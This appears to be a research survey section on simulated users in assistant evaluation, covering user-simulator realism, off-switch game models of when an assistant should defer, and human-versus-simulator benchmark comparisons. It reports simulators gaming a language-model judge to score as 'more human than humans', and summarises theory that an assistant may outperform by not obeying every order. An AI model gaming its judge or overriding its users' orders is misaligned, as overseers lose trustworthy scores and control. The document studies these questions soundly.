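Naous and colleagues built a simulator, UserLM, by fine-tuning a language model on the users' side of WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. For each conversation, they gave UserLM a short summary of what the user wanted. They kept the summaries vague because a simulator with a fully specified goal tends to repeat it word for word. UserLM also learned when to end a conversation.

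That choice gives up some of the control that makes simulated users attractive. If the summary leaves out details, the simulator has to invent them, and the scorer can't check the result against requirements that nobody wrote down. Human records also show people still working out what they wanted, but not the goals they would have reached with a different assistant, so a simulator has to extrapolate when a new assistant asks something the old ones never did. Naous and colleagues recommend simulation only for finding flaws that affect broad populations, and recommend working with real people to learn about experts and particular groups.

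### Three ways to judge a simulator

Researchers who want more realistic simulators disagree about how to recognize one. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) listed two separate requirements: simulated users should behave as real users do in similar situations, and tests that use them should be able to tell better systems from worse ones. In *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, Bernard and Balog (2024) proposed that a simulator for training should act like real users, while a simulator for evaluation should predict how well an assistant will perform with them. They found cases where the simulator that acted more like real users was worse at predicting the assistant's performance.

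**Resemblance to human messages.** If a simulator were perfectly humanlike in every situation, any result obtained with it would also hold for people. No other criterion offers as strong a guarantee. But resemblance is hard to measure because the same person could reasonably have said many different things. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue against scoring a simulator by how closely it matches the one recorded reply. They have a language model compare the real reply with a simulated one, and reward the simulator when the model can't tell which is which.

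This test can mislead when the simulator learns which replies the judge rates as human. The judge gives a score from 1, if the real reply seems more human, to 7, if the simulated one does. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that the judge rated some simulators as substantially more human than the humans. They took this as a sign that the simulators were gaming the test, and stopped giving extra reward for scores above 5.

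**Effect fidelity.** Most experiments compare two conditions, such as an assistant that may ask and one that may not. A simulator has to reproduce the difference between them, and an error that is the same in both cancels out. Suppose people object to 10% of an assistant's careful actions and 30% of its hasty ones. Simulator A objects to 20% of each, and simulator B objects to 30% and 50%. A is closer to people in both conditions but shows no effect of haste. B objects too often but reproduces the 20-point difference.

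The problem also occurs in real data. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three language models predict the answers of 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in an experiment on climate attitudes and behaviour. When the researchers chose the prompt that brought the simulated answers closest to those of untreated participants, the error in the estimated treatment effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. The study simulated survey answers, not conversations, but many researchers also choose prompts for simulated users by how realistic the output looks.

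A simulator needs to get the size of an effect right as well as its direction. Bernard and Balog imagine two assistants that score 0.1 and 0.2 with real users. One simulator gives them 0.05 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.15 and 0.25. Both simulators rank the assistants correctly, but the first shows a sixteenfold improvement where real users show a doubling. If the better assistant also asked more questions, that exaggeration could make almost any number of questions seem worthwhile.

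Yet a simulator can get the effect right and still mislead. Simulator B objects to half of an assistant's hasty actions, while people object to only three in ten. A developer who relied on B might let the assistant act first and count on users to stop it. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) reports simulators much like B, which came close to the human effect but pushed back far too often.

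Suh and colleagues would evaluate each simulator by training an assistant with it and having real people judge how well the assistant serves them. This measures what developers ultimately want, and nobody has to decide in advance which features of human conversation matter. But it is expensive, because each full test requires training a new assistant and running a study with human participants.

DiscoverLLM shows why a good result with people does not prove that a simulator is realistic. Its simulated users never change their minds, but in a study with 75 people, 84% of those who wrote with the resulting assistant rated the interaction at least 7 out of 10, compared with 78% for the untrained model. That gap amounts to one or two people, because the participants were split among three assistants, so it is weak evidence even that the training improved the assistant. A larger gap would still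 not show that real users never backtrack, since the simulator may have helped simply by rewarding the assistant for offering options. Satisfaction with an essay is also little evidence of whether the assistant would wait for approval before doing something the user can't undo.

### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions that experiments can address:

- Does it matter for deference that people sometimes give answers or approvals that go against their own goals?
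- Does it matter how people answer, including how much they reveal before the assistant asks?
- Do simulated users correct an assistant when people would, and in the same way?
- Which kinds of conclusion transfer to people: success rates, rankings of assistants, the effects of a change, or the benefits of training?

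## Consistency and noise: how a user's reliability changes the value of deferring

When an assistant defers, the outcome depends on how well the user decides. Even if a person and a simulated user have the same goal, the person may be more likely to approve something that goes against it. The off-switch game, a mathematical model with a single decision, shows when such mistakes make deferring the wrong choice.

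### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an assistant considering one action, such as deleting a folder. The action is worth U to the user, but the assistant has only a probability distribution over U. The assistant has three options. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the user to either allow it, which yields U, or switch the assistant off, which yields 0.

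A perfectly rational user allows the action only when U is not negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], while the better of the other two options is worth max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worth less, and it is worth more whenever the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative. Even an assistant that is 99% sure of its action loses nothing by waiting, because this user will stop it only when it is wrong.

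The result depends on the link between the user's decision and U. If the user tossed a coin, waiting would yield U half the time and 0 the other half, which can't beat the better of acting and stopping. Real users fall somewhere in between, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent them with a formula for the probability that the user allows the action:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

The user is perfectly rational when β is 0, and their choices get closer to a coin toss as β grows. With β = 1, the user wrongly allows an action worth −2 about 12% of the time and an action worth −0.2 about 45% of the time. Under this formula, people are therefore more likely to make mistakes when less is at stake.

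If the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π′(U) is how steeply the chance of approval rises with the value of the action, and P(C) is the chance that the user overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is what the assistant gains because the user knows something about U, and the second is what it would lose if the user overruled it at random. Waiting is better when the assistant is uncertain enough, and the user reliable enough, for the first term to be larger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure that it should keep driving, and it would learn almost nothing from the toddler pressing a big red button, so it shouldn't offer the button.

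In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) extend the question to a user who gives an order at every step. They prove that the best possible assistant follows every order if and only if the user is perfectly rational. With any other user, an assistant can do better by using the orders to estimate the user's goal and acting on that estimate. The less rational the user, the more the assistant eventually gains, but the gain takes longer because each order reveals less about the goal. The proof assumes that the assistant's model of the user is correct. In their simulations, an assistant whose model left out some of what the user cared about could do worse than one that obeyed every order.

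An assistant tuned on a very reliable simulated user could treat a real person's orders as stronger evidence than they are. Milli and colleagues show that a wrong estimate of β can change what the theoretically best assistant does. The error doesn't change the actions of a simpler assistant that acts on whichever goal makes the user's past orders most probable, because it only rescales the estimated goal and leaves the same action looking best. But their model attaches no penalty to orders, so neither assistant has to decide whether a question is worth interrupting the user.

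### When interrupting has a cost

The original off-switch game also has no penalty for interrupting the user. Suppose interrupting the user reduces the payoff by 0.4, and the user gives the wrong answer with probability ε (the answer error rate), whether the action is good or bad. The action is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3. These numbers and the error rates below are hypothetical.

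- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1.
- Stopping is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.7 × (1 − ε) − 0.3 × 2ε − 0.4 = 0.3 − 1.3ε.

Deferring beats acting only if ε is below 0.2/1.3, or about 0.154.

| User | ε | Value of deferring | Value of acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0 | 0.300 | 0.1 | Defer |
| Simulated user | 0.02 | 0.274 | 0.1 | Defer |
| Break-even point | 0.154 | 0.100 | 0.1 | Either |
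| Person | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.1 | Act |

An experimenter who tested only the simulated user would conclude that the assistant gains 0.174 each time it defers. But the assistant would lose 0.06 each time it deferred to these people, even though the assistant, the action and the goal are the same.

The larger the penalty for interrupting users, the less often they need to be wrong to reverse the verdict. If users are wrong 20% of the time, deferring is still better than acting as long as the penalty is below 0.34. With no penalty, deferring remains better until users are wrong 46% of the time. User errors are therefore most likely to overturn a result when deferring was only moderately better than acting with the simulated user.

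When a user is unreliable, the assistant should sometimes stop rather than act without asking. Suppose the bad outcome is worth −10 instead of −2. Acting at once is now worth −2.3, so the best alternative to deferring is to stop, which is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.3 − 3.7ε, which is positive only if ε is below about 0.081. It is worth 0.226 with the simulated user and −0.44 with the person. An assistant tuned on the simulated user would therefore keep proposing a dangerous action that people approve too often, when it should stop.

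A single error rate also combines two different mistakes. In the first version of the example, wrongly refusing good actions lowers the value of deferring by 0.7 times the rate of such refusals, and wrongly approving bad ones lowers it by 0.6 times the rate of such approvals. A user who approves everything without reading never refuses a good action but approves every bad one. Deferring to this user is worth 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, which is the value of acting minus the penalty for a pointless interruption. An experimenter testing whether approval works as a safeguard needs the two rates separately.

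The constant ε is a simplification. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds random noise to the value that the user assigns to each option. Like the formula with β, this makes mistakes common when two options are close in value and rare when they are far apart. Under either model, people would make fewer serious mistakes than a constant ε implies. Neither model describes someone who approves out of habit and is therefore as likely to approve a disastrous action as a slightly harmful one.

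Lower reliability can even increase deference when more than one assistant is involved. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, study two assistants that can each act or ask for supervision. The human picks the best available option with some probability and the worst one otherwise. When the assistants are unsure whether their interests conflict, one of them sometimes becomes more willing to accept supervision as the human becomes less rational. Dable-Heath and colleagues call this result counterintuitive.

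### Random and systematic errors

Suppose that a user is wrong 20% of the time because she is distracted, and that her mistakes are independent of one another. If the assistant asks three times and follows the majority, it gets a wrong verdict only when at least two answers are wrong:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

The error rate falls from 20% to 10.4%, which is below the break-even point in the example. But three separate interruptions with a penalty of 0.4 each would far outweigh the benefit, because deferring beats acting only if the total penalty for the three questions is less than about 0.465.

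Now suppose the assistant asks whether it may "purge" the old drafts, and one person in five thinks this means tidying them up. Someone who misreads the word will probably misread it again, so repeating the question leaves the error rate at 20%. Rewording the question might help, because the misreading depends on the word "purge".

Asking twice can also detect random errors. Two independent answers that are each wrong 20% of the time will disagree 32% of the time. If a user makes the same error every time, the answers always agree, and the experimenter can find the error only by comparing them with what the user wanted. That comparison is hard with a real user but easy with a simulated one, because the simulated user's goal is on record.

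The same distinction limits what experimenters gain from running a simulator thousands of times. More runs average out its random errors but don't remove any systematic difference from people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested language models on tasks from behavioural economics and found several such differences, including a reversed endowment effect. People tend to value a thing more once they own it, but the models showed the opposite pattern. If that carried over to deference experiments, a simulated user might be too willing, in every run, to let an assistant replace or delete what it already has. Huang found that a simulator based on a GPT model made a systematic error in conversation, correcting the position it was supposed to hold.

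A simulator can also respond to a change in the right direction but weigh the options differently from people. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), 12 models chose between standard and premium versions of various products, with the purchase presented as either a treat or a routine replacement. Every model chose the premium version more often when it was a treat, as people do, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. People buying a treat are also expected to care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type showed both changes, and 12% showed the reverse of both. The study had no human participants, so its expectations about people come from earlier research and a theory of choice.

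When an assistant asks whether the user wants the cheaper product or the better one, how a simulated user responds to price matters more than how often it chooses the premium product overall. It may choose the better product about as often as people do and still give the wrong answer when the price rises. The assistant would then learn a trade-off between price and quality that its real users don't make.

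### How regular language models are when they choose

By 2024 there was evidence that language models predict more rational choices than people make. GPT-4o was given thousands of pairs of gambles and predicted which one a person would take. When it reasoned step by step first, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always picking the gamble with the higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. Results were similar when models took the role of a participant and made the choice themselves. Without the reasoning, the models were noisier but not much more like people, and their predictions still matched people's choices only moderately well.

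*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) compared 11 language models with people in nine experiments on business decisions such as ordering stock, bidding in auctions and forecasting demand. The models received the same tasks and nearly the same instructions as the human participants, and they often reproduced the effects found in the original experiments. Qwen-72B, one of the best, reproduced the results of seven of the nine, including the finding that people order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one.

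The models did much worse at reproducing the spread of human decisions. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the simulated answers would have to shift to match the human distribution. In four experiments, differences in spread accounted for over 70% of the gap between people and LLaMA-70B. When deciding how much of a high-profit product to stock, people chose a wide range of quantities, while even strong models repeated a few values, a pattern Zhang and colleagues call variance collapse.

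A simulated user can only approve or refuse a plan, so variance collapse would mean giving the same verdict nearly every time. If 80 people in 100 would approve a plan and 20 would refuse it, a simulator might approve it in all 100 runs. Its verdict would match the majority's, but researchers would never see what the assistant does after a refusal.

A model whose answers vary too little is not necessarily too rational, as the forecasting experiment shows. Participants predicted the next day's demand, and Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly they changed their forecasts after an error. The ideal value was 0 in a stable market and 0.94 in an unstable one. People scored 0.59 and 0.89. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, LLaMA-70B and Qwen-72B scored between 0.15 and 0.40 in the stable market and between 0.26 and 0.71 in the unstable one. The models reacted less than people in both markets, which put them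 closer to the ideal than people in the stable market and further from it in the unstable one.

Asking LLaMA-70B to explain its reasoning first often moved its average decision closer to the human average, but did little to bring the spread of its decisions closer to the human spread. In many of the experiments, the model often gave uncertainty as a reason to repeat the same choice, and simulated participants who did this more were less like people. Changing the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words gave more consistent improvements. This is an easy way to add variety, but there is no reason to expect the added randomness to produce mistakes where people make them.

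Zhang and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before they answer. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models, including reasoning models, and 360 people the same gambles. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always followed the rule of maximizing expected payoff, while people's choices were almost unrelated to that rule, with a correlation of 0.14. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were less rational but still did not choose much like people. Among leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with the human participants, at 0.42.

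Ge and colleagues also measured decisiveness, the average share of choices that went to the more popular option in each situation. It is 1 if every choice is the same and 0.5 if choices are evenly split. All the leading models were more decisive than the human participants. This is good evidence that one model doesn't reproduce the variety in a population, but much weaker evidence about how often any one person would change their answer if asked again, because the comparison sets repeated runs of one model against single answers from many different people. If 60 people in 100 always prefer the first gamble and 40 always prefer the second, their decisiveness is only 0.6 even though no one ever changes their answer.

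The conversational models were also inconsistent in a way that repeated runs would not reveal. Changing the order of the gambles, or describing them as losses instead of gains, affected their choices considerably more than it affected people's. A simulated user based on such a model might consistently approve a deletion when asked "delete or keep?" but refuse it when asked "keep or delete?". An experimenter can randomize the order, which turns this systematic error into a random one.

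Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, come closer to measuring the consistency of individual players. They fitted a statistical model to the choices of people and of five language models, with one parameter for how reliably a player picks the option that looks best to them. In the Iowa Gambling Task, where players learn by trial and error which decks of cards pay off, this parameter was higher for all five models than for people. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, where players see ten red and blue boxes and bet on the colour of the one hiding a coin, only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were more consistent than people. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were less consistent.

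One result from the second task bears directly on ε, because the better choice is obvious when, for example, six boxes are red and four are blue. All five models picked the more common colour almost every time. People did so less consistently, especially when the numbers were close. But the researchers tested the models as players and did not ask them to act like people. A model told to play a careless user might have chosen differently.

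More advanced models may be too rational to stand in for people in some tasks but not others. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more humanlike answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. Approving an action usually involves both, since the user has to predict what the action will do and decide whether they want that. If the pattern holds for simulated users, a more advanced model may simulate a user's preferences more realistically but still predict the action's effects better than a real user would.

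### What kinds of mistakes simulated users make

None of these gambling and business tasks measures how often a user's answer to an assistant goes against the user's own goal. Researchers sometimes check this directly for simulated users. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) is a benchmark of 516 tasks in which an assistant uses apps such as email and online shopping for a user, and has to consult them when a request is impossible, incomplete or in need of approval. The simulated user's prompt lists likely questions with their answers. The researchers read 312 of its replies and judged four (1.3%) incorrect. Deferring to this user in the worked example would be worth 0.283, almost as much as deferring to one who is never wrong. But this user, like the simulator that Sehwag and colleagues checked, was given the right answers, and the researchers collected no human replies for comparison.

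Simulated users make more mistakes when they have to follow a long set of instructions. Annotators found 47 user errors in 100 airline conversations from τ²-Bench. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), a benchmark in which simulated users ask an assistant about data in electronic health records, breaks such errors down by type. Of the errors that made the researchers rerun a conversation, 41.8% involved the simulated user leaving out a condition, 19.5% involved it ending the conversation too early, and 15.6% involved it taking an action that its instructions did not include. Confirming an incorrect value, the error closest to a mistaken approval, was one of several rarer types that together made up 7.7%.

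These are mostly failures to follow a script. They may look like human carelessness, but they have different causes and probably occur at different points in a conversation. Rerunning the faulty conversations also removes these failures from the results. This is sensible in a test of the assistant, which shouldn't lose points because the simulator forgot its instructions, but it lowers ε in an experiment where ε may already be too low.

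People also make mistakes that simulated users seldom produce unless the experimenter asks for them:

- **Inattention.** A busy person may approve a list of changes after reading the first line. A language model receives the whole list each time and has nothing else to do. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had to script the brush-offs of their inattentive user.
- **Misreading.** A person may not know a technical term or may overlook a "not". Simulated users usually understand the assistant's wording, and they may share its reading of an ambiguous phrase.
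- **A changed mind.** The goal stays in the simulator's prompt from beginning to end. A simulated user usually revises it only when told to, like Chen and colleagues' Mind Changer.

A changed mind isn't really an error by the user, though a scorer that holds only the original goal will count it as one.

The evidence that simulators rarely do these things unprompted is mostly indirect. *TRACER* (2026), which presents a method for training more realistic simulators, found that typos, filler words and unfinished sentences are common in real customers' messages but often missing from those of ordinary simulators. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users keep cooperating when the assistant makes errors. Both findings are consistent with simulated users being too attentive, though a person can make typos and still know exactly what they are approving.

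The closest to a direct comparison is a study by Seshadri and colleagues, who gave people and simulated users the same shopping tasks from τ-bench. They examined 45 failed conversations from each group, matched for difficulty, and judged who was at fault. The user alone was at fault in 28 of the human conversations and 18 of the simulated ones, while the assistant alone was at fault in 11 of the human conversations and 22 of the simulated ones. Seshadri and colleagues attribute the human failures to ambiguity, misunderstanding and following only part of the instructions.

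This supports the view that people are less reliable than simulated users, but it doesn't give a value of ε for either. The figures cover only failed conversations, and a user can cause a failure by leaving out information as well as by giving a wrong answer. The participants were also following written instructions about someone else's purchases, so they could forget, for example, that the customer wanted to exchange a pet bed. A real customer is less likely to forget that, so the study may overstate how often people make mistakes about their own goals.

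None of these studies measured ε for people and simulated users on the same questions. An experiment that did so would need to count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately. Repeating some requests later in the session would show how many of the errors are random. In the worked example, about 300 independent answers would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 20% from the break-even rate of 15.4%. Because people may misremember an assigned goal, some requests should concern things that participants already own or want, such as their files.

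## Answering style: what simulated and real users reveal

Two users who have the same goal, and are never mistaken about it, can still differ in how much they reveal without being asked. One user might put every detail into the opening message, while another types three words and waits for questions. An assistant deciding whether to ask a question faces a different problem with each of them.

### People and simulators on the same tasks

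Zhou and colleagues compared real and simulated users directly. They paid 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in 165 airline and shop tasks from τ-bench. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, producing 495 conversations. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. Twenty-seven were general-purpose models, and four had extra training to make them behave like users or like people. The assistant in the main comparison was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so any difference in the conversations began with the user.

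They measured users' behaviour along four dimensions:

- **Communication style** includes the length of messages, how much the length varies, and how often the user is polite.
- **Information pattern** covers how much the user reveals and how early. It includes the length of the opening message, the number of identifiers per turn (order numbers, email addresses and the like), and the share of the user's words that fall in the first two turns.
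- **Clarification** covers hedging, expressions of certainty, and questions that the user puts to the assistant.
- **Error reaction** covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

For each measure, a similarity score compares the simulator's average M with the human average H:

Dice = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

The score is 100 when the averages are equal and 0 when only one of them is zero. The last column gives the score calculated from each row's figures. Some of the largest differences involve GPT-4o, an old model that many published experiments used as the simulated user, and UserLM, the simulator that Naous and colleagues trained on real users' messages.

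| Measure | People | Simulator | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | 7 |
| Turns with a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | 48 |
| Turns with hedging | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) | 67 |
| Turns that express certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM) | 17 |
| Identifiers per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM) | 70 |

In one task, a human customer and a customer simulated by GPT-4o both opened by asking to return an air purifier because it didn't work well. When the assistant asked for a name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same details in a full sentence and added that it didn't remember the order number. Later, when it confirmed the return, it repeated the item, the order number and the refund method. The simulated conversation took three user turns and the human one took eight. The person had given the details requested,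 but the assistant failed to find the account and had to ask again. The form of the answer may have mattered as much as its content here, although a single pair of conversations could also differ by chance.

Zhou and colleagues combine their measures into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 · (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6.

D1 to D4 are the average similarity scores for the four dimensions. ECE is the average gap between the assistant's success rates with the simulator and with people, after sorting the tasks into five levels of difficulty. Eval measures how closely a model's ratings of the assistant match participants' ratings in a survey after each conversation.

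The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. When Zhou and colleagues compared the groups of human participants with one another, people scored 92.7, so the groups were much closer to one another than the best simulator was to people. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. The index tended to rise with general ability only among OpenAI's models.

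GPT-5.1 also rated the assistant as much more humanlike than participants did, by 1.11 points. Its ratings were higher for willingness to use the assistant again but slightly lower for task completion. Experimenters should therefore not assume that people would agree with a simulated user about whether the assistant asked too many questions.

### How to read the index

Information pattern matters most for deference, and simulators scored higher on it than on communication style. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 86.6 for information pattern and 45.1 for communication style. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest information pattern score, 88.9, while no simulator scored above 60.8 for style. A simulated user who says "please" too often probably won't distort a deference experiment much, but one who hedges is more likely to, because an assistant may take "I think I might want to return this" as a reason to ask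 for confirmation that the user doesn't need.

The similarity score also doesn't show the direction of a difference. A simulator that reveals half as much as people gets the same score as one that reveals twice as much, though they would distort an experiment in opposite directions. And because the score depends on the ratio of two averages, it can be very low even when the difference is tiny, if the behaviour is rare. On 50 of the tasks, people asked the assistant to clarify something in 0.8% of turns and GPT-5-mini never did, which gives a similarity of 0, the lowest possible score.

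On the same 50 tasks, people put 32% of their words into their first two turns, while GPT-5-mini put in 43%. This is the study's most direct measure of front-loading, but part of the difference could come from the simulator's shorter conversations. In the air purifier task, the first two turns are two-thirds of the simulator's conversation and a quarter of the person's, so the simulator would have had the higher share even if both had opened with identical messages.

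People and simulated users can also have the same average turn length but differ in how much their turns vary. In Seshadri and colleagues' comparison, both wrote about the same number of words per turn, even though the simulated users were polite twice as often. That is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that very short turns almost disappear with simulated users, because a person who alternates between two words and twenty has the same average as a simulator that always writes eleven.

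### Easier conversations

GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users create an "easy mode" because they supply information early, cooperate after mistakes and rarely get annoyed.

The study measured the difference in success, but the explanation is an inference because the study didn't change one habit at a time. The assistant did worse with all four specially trained simulators, including UserLM, which put the most specific details into its messages, than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to these small models being poor at following a complicated role. That is plausible, and it shows that a low success rate isn't evidence that a simulated user is realistic.

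The human data have a similar problem. As in Seshadri and colleagues' study, participants were pursuing somebody else's goals and may have overlooked some of them. Paid participants may also write shorter messages than customers who badly want a refund. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen out conversations in which participants played their role poorly. In a test on 51 conversations, it rejected six of the 40 that one of the researchers had accepted. The screening was sensible, but it probably removed some of the careless and erratic behaviour that distinguishes people from simulators.

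Participants' judgments of success often differed from the benchmark's scores as well. Of the conversations scored as failures, participants considered 70.6% successful, and of those scored as passes, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these mismatches are scoring errors, because the scorer accepts only one final state of the database. But a participant who can't see the database may also leave satisfied with a wrong booking.

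The behavioural measures rely on lists of words and patterns, so "instead" counts as a change of approach whether or not the assistant has made a mistake. The error-reaction scores therefore describe how customers talk in general, and are weak evidence of how they respond to a particular error. Zhou and colleagues repeated the simulations for five of the simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant, and the simulators ranked in largely the same order. They did not repeat the human conversations, so nobody knows whether people would have answered a different assistant in the same way.

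### Messages to a search assistant

Evidence from other tasks makes it less likely that the differences are specific to τ-bench. In *AUTOSIM*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) studied conversational search, in which a user looks for information over several turns. They used TREC iKAT, a public benchmark that includes conversations, facts about each user, and expert judgements of which passages are relevant.

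With its default prompt, the simulated user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for human users. It was polite in 21% of its messages, compared with 12% for humans, and wrote no very short messages, compared with 5% for humans. A classifier used to tell simulated messages from human ones reached an AUC of 0.88, which means that, given one random message of each kind, it would rate the simulated one as more likely to be simulated 88% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Each of three human annotators also identified the simulator in at least 28 of 30 trials.

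Zerhoudi and colleagues also tested whether the difference affects the result of an experiment by feeding both kinds of message to the same keyword search engine. On 116 turns from the 2024 edition of the benchmark, the human messages found nothing relevant 86% of the time, compared with 43% for the simulator's messages. An experimenter who relied on the simulator would have missed more than half of the failures that occurred with human messages.

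Even when Zerhoudi and colleagues told the simulator to be brief and it wrote about nine words, it still got clearly better search results than people did, so length was not the main reason. The passages it retrieved also had almost no overlap with those that the human messages retrieved. This suggests that the simulator was often asking for something else that was easier to find, rather than just describing the same need more fully. In a deference experiment, a simulated user like this could make a clarifying question look unnecessary by replacing a vague wish with a clear one that the real user never had.

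The effect did not appear in an easier set of 41 turns, where people's own messages worked reasonably well. The benchmark's organizers wrote the "human" messages specifically for it. These messages are a better guide than a language model's to how people phrase a search, but their writers did not need an answer.

### Coding and writing

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) studied people who had needs of their own. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT, and had a language model summarize what each user wanted. Each of 24 simulators then used these summaries to hold its own conversations with an assistant.

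To compare behaviour rather than topics, the researchers had a language model describe six aspects of each user's behaviour, including how the user made requests, supplied context and reacted to replies. They converted the descriptions into vectors, grouped them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour, and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each cluster. Fifteen annotators checked the clusters by picking the odd one out of three descriptions, and were right 86.7% of the time.

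The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two groups are spread over the clusters in the same way and grows as they separate. Two groups of real users with similar goals had a divergence of 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The closest general-purpose simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, diverged from real users by 0.246 for coding and 0.466 for writing. Simulated users differed from real users especially in writing tasks, where people often have to discover what they want.

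Simulators resembled people more closely in how they made requests and supplied context than in their style and the kinds of conversational move they made. Supplying context includes whether users reveal it at once or gradually, so this agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that simulators do differ from people in how they give information, but less than they differ in style. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced some demanding behaviour in coding, such as rejecting a proposed solution, but not terse commands or purely businesslike exchanges. It also added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users seldom showed.

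The two studies rank individual simulators very differently, so a good score on one task is little reason to trust a simulator on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the closest to people here but among the furthest from them on τ-bench. HumanLM-opinion, a small trained model, came last of 31 on τ-bench but did about as well as the best simulators on coding.

Many of the simulators also behaved like one another. In 30% of the comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, much lower than between any simulator and people. If an assistant's questions appear useful with three such simulators, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three may differ from people in the same way.

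Part of the measured gap may come from the difference in assistants. The real users had talked to ChatGPT, while the simulated users talked to a Qwen model, and people adapt to the assistant they are using. The comparison between two groups of real users doesn't correct for this, since both groups had used ChatGPT. The summaries of users' goals also left out background that the real users had in mind.

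### Shoppers with a helpful and an unhelpful assistant

In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking to two different assistants, so they could check how users' behavior changes with the assistant. They paid 897 participants to look for clothes and shoes, and collected 4,146 conversations. Unlike the participants in the τ-bench study, these followed their own tastes, though they didn't have to buy anything.

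About 80% of the shopping tasks went to a helpful assistant. The rest went to an unhelpful one with a worse search engine and a prompt that made it subtly misread requests, ask tangential questions and return to points the user had already settled. Participants reported frustration in 16% of turns with the unhelpful assistant and 6% with the helpful one. They reported satisfaction in 23% and 38% of turns, respectively.

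Meshi and colleagues then let simulated shoppers based on Google's Gemini models talk to both assistants. The simplest simulated shopper behaved quite differently from people, even though it was told in its prompt that real users often give short responses. The table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap.

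| Behaviour | Two groups of people, helpful assistant | People and simulator, helpful assistant | People and simulator, unhelpful assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Number of words | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Stating a preference | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

The third row is the most relevant to deference. With a helpful assistant, the simulator stated its preferences in a pattern not too far from people's. With an assistant that asked poor questions, the two patterns had little in common. The distance doesn't show how the simulator differed from people, but *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that it stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the unhelpful assistant. An experiment with this simulator would be a poor test of whether an assistant asks too many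 questions, since it would put up with questions that annoy people.

A classifier trained on the conversations could tell people from simulators with 99% accuracy, and a simpler one that used only words and word pairs reached 92%. These figures cover all three simulators that Meshi and colleagues built, including two that had learned from the human conversations and adapted better to the unhelpful assistant. High accuracy doesn't show that the differences matter, because a classifier could succeed just by detecting flawless punctuation, which has no bearing on whether a question is useful.

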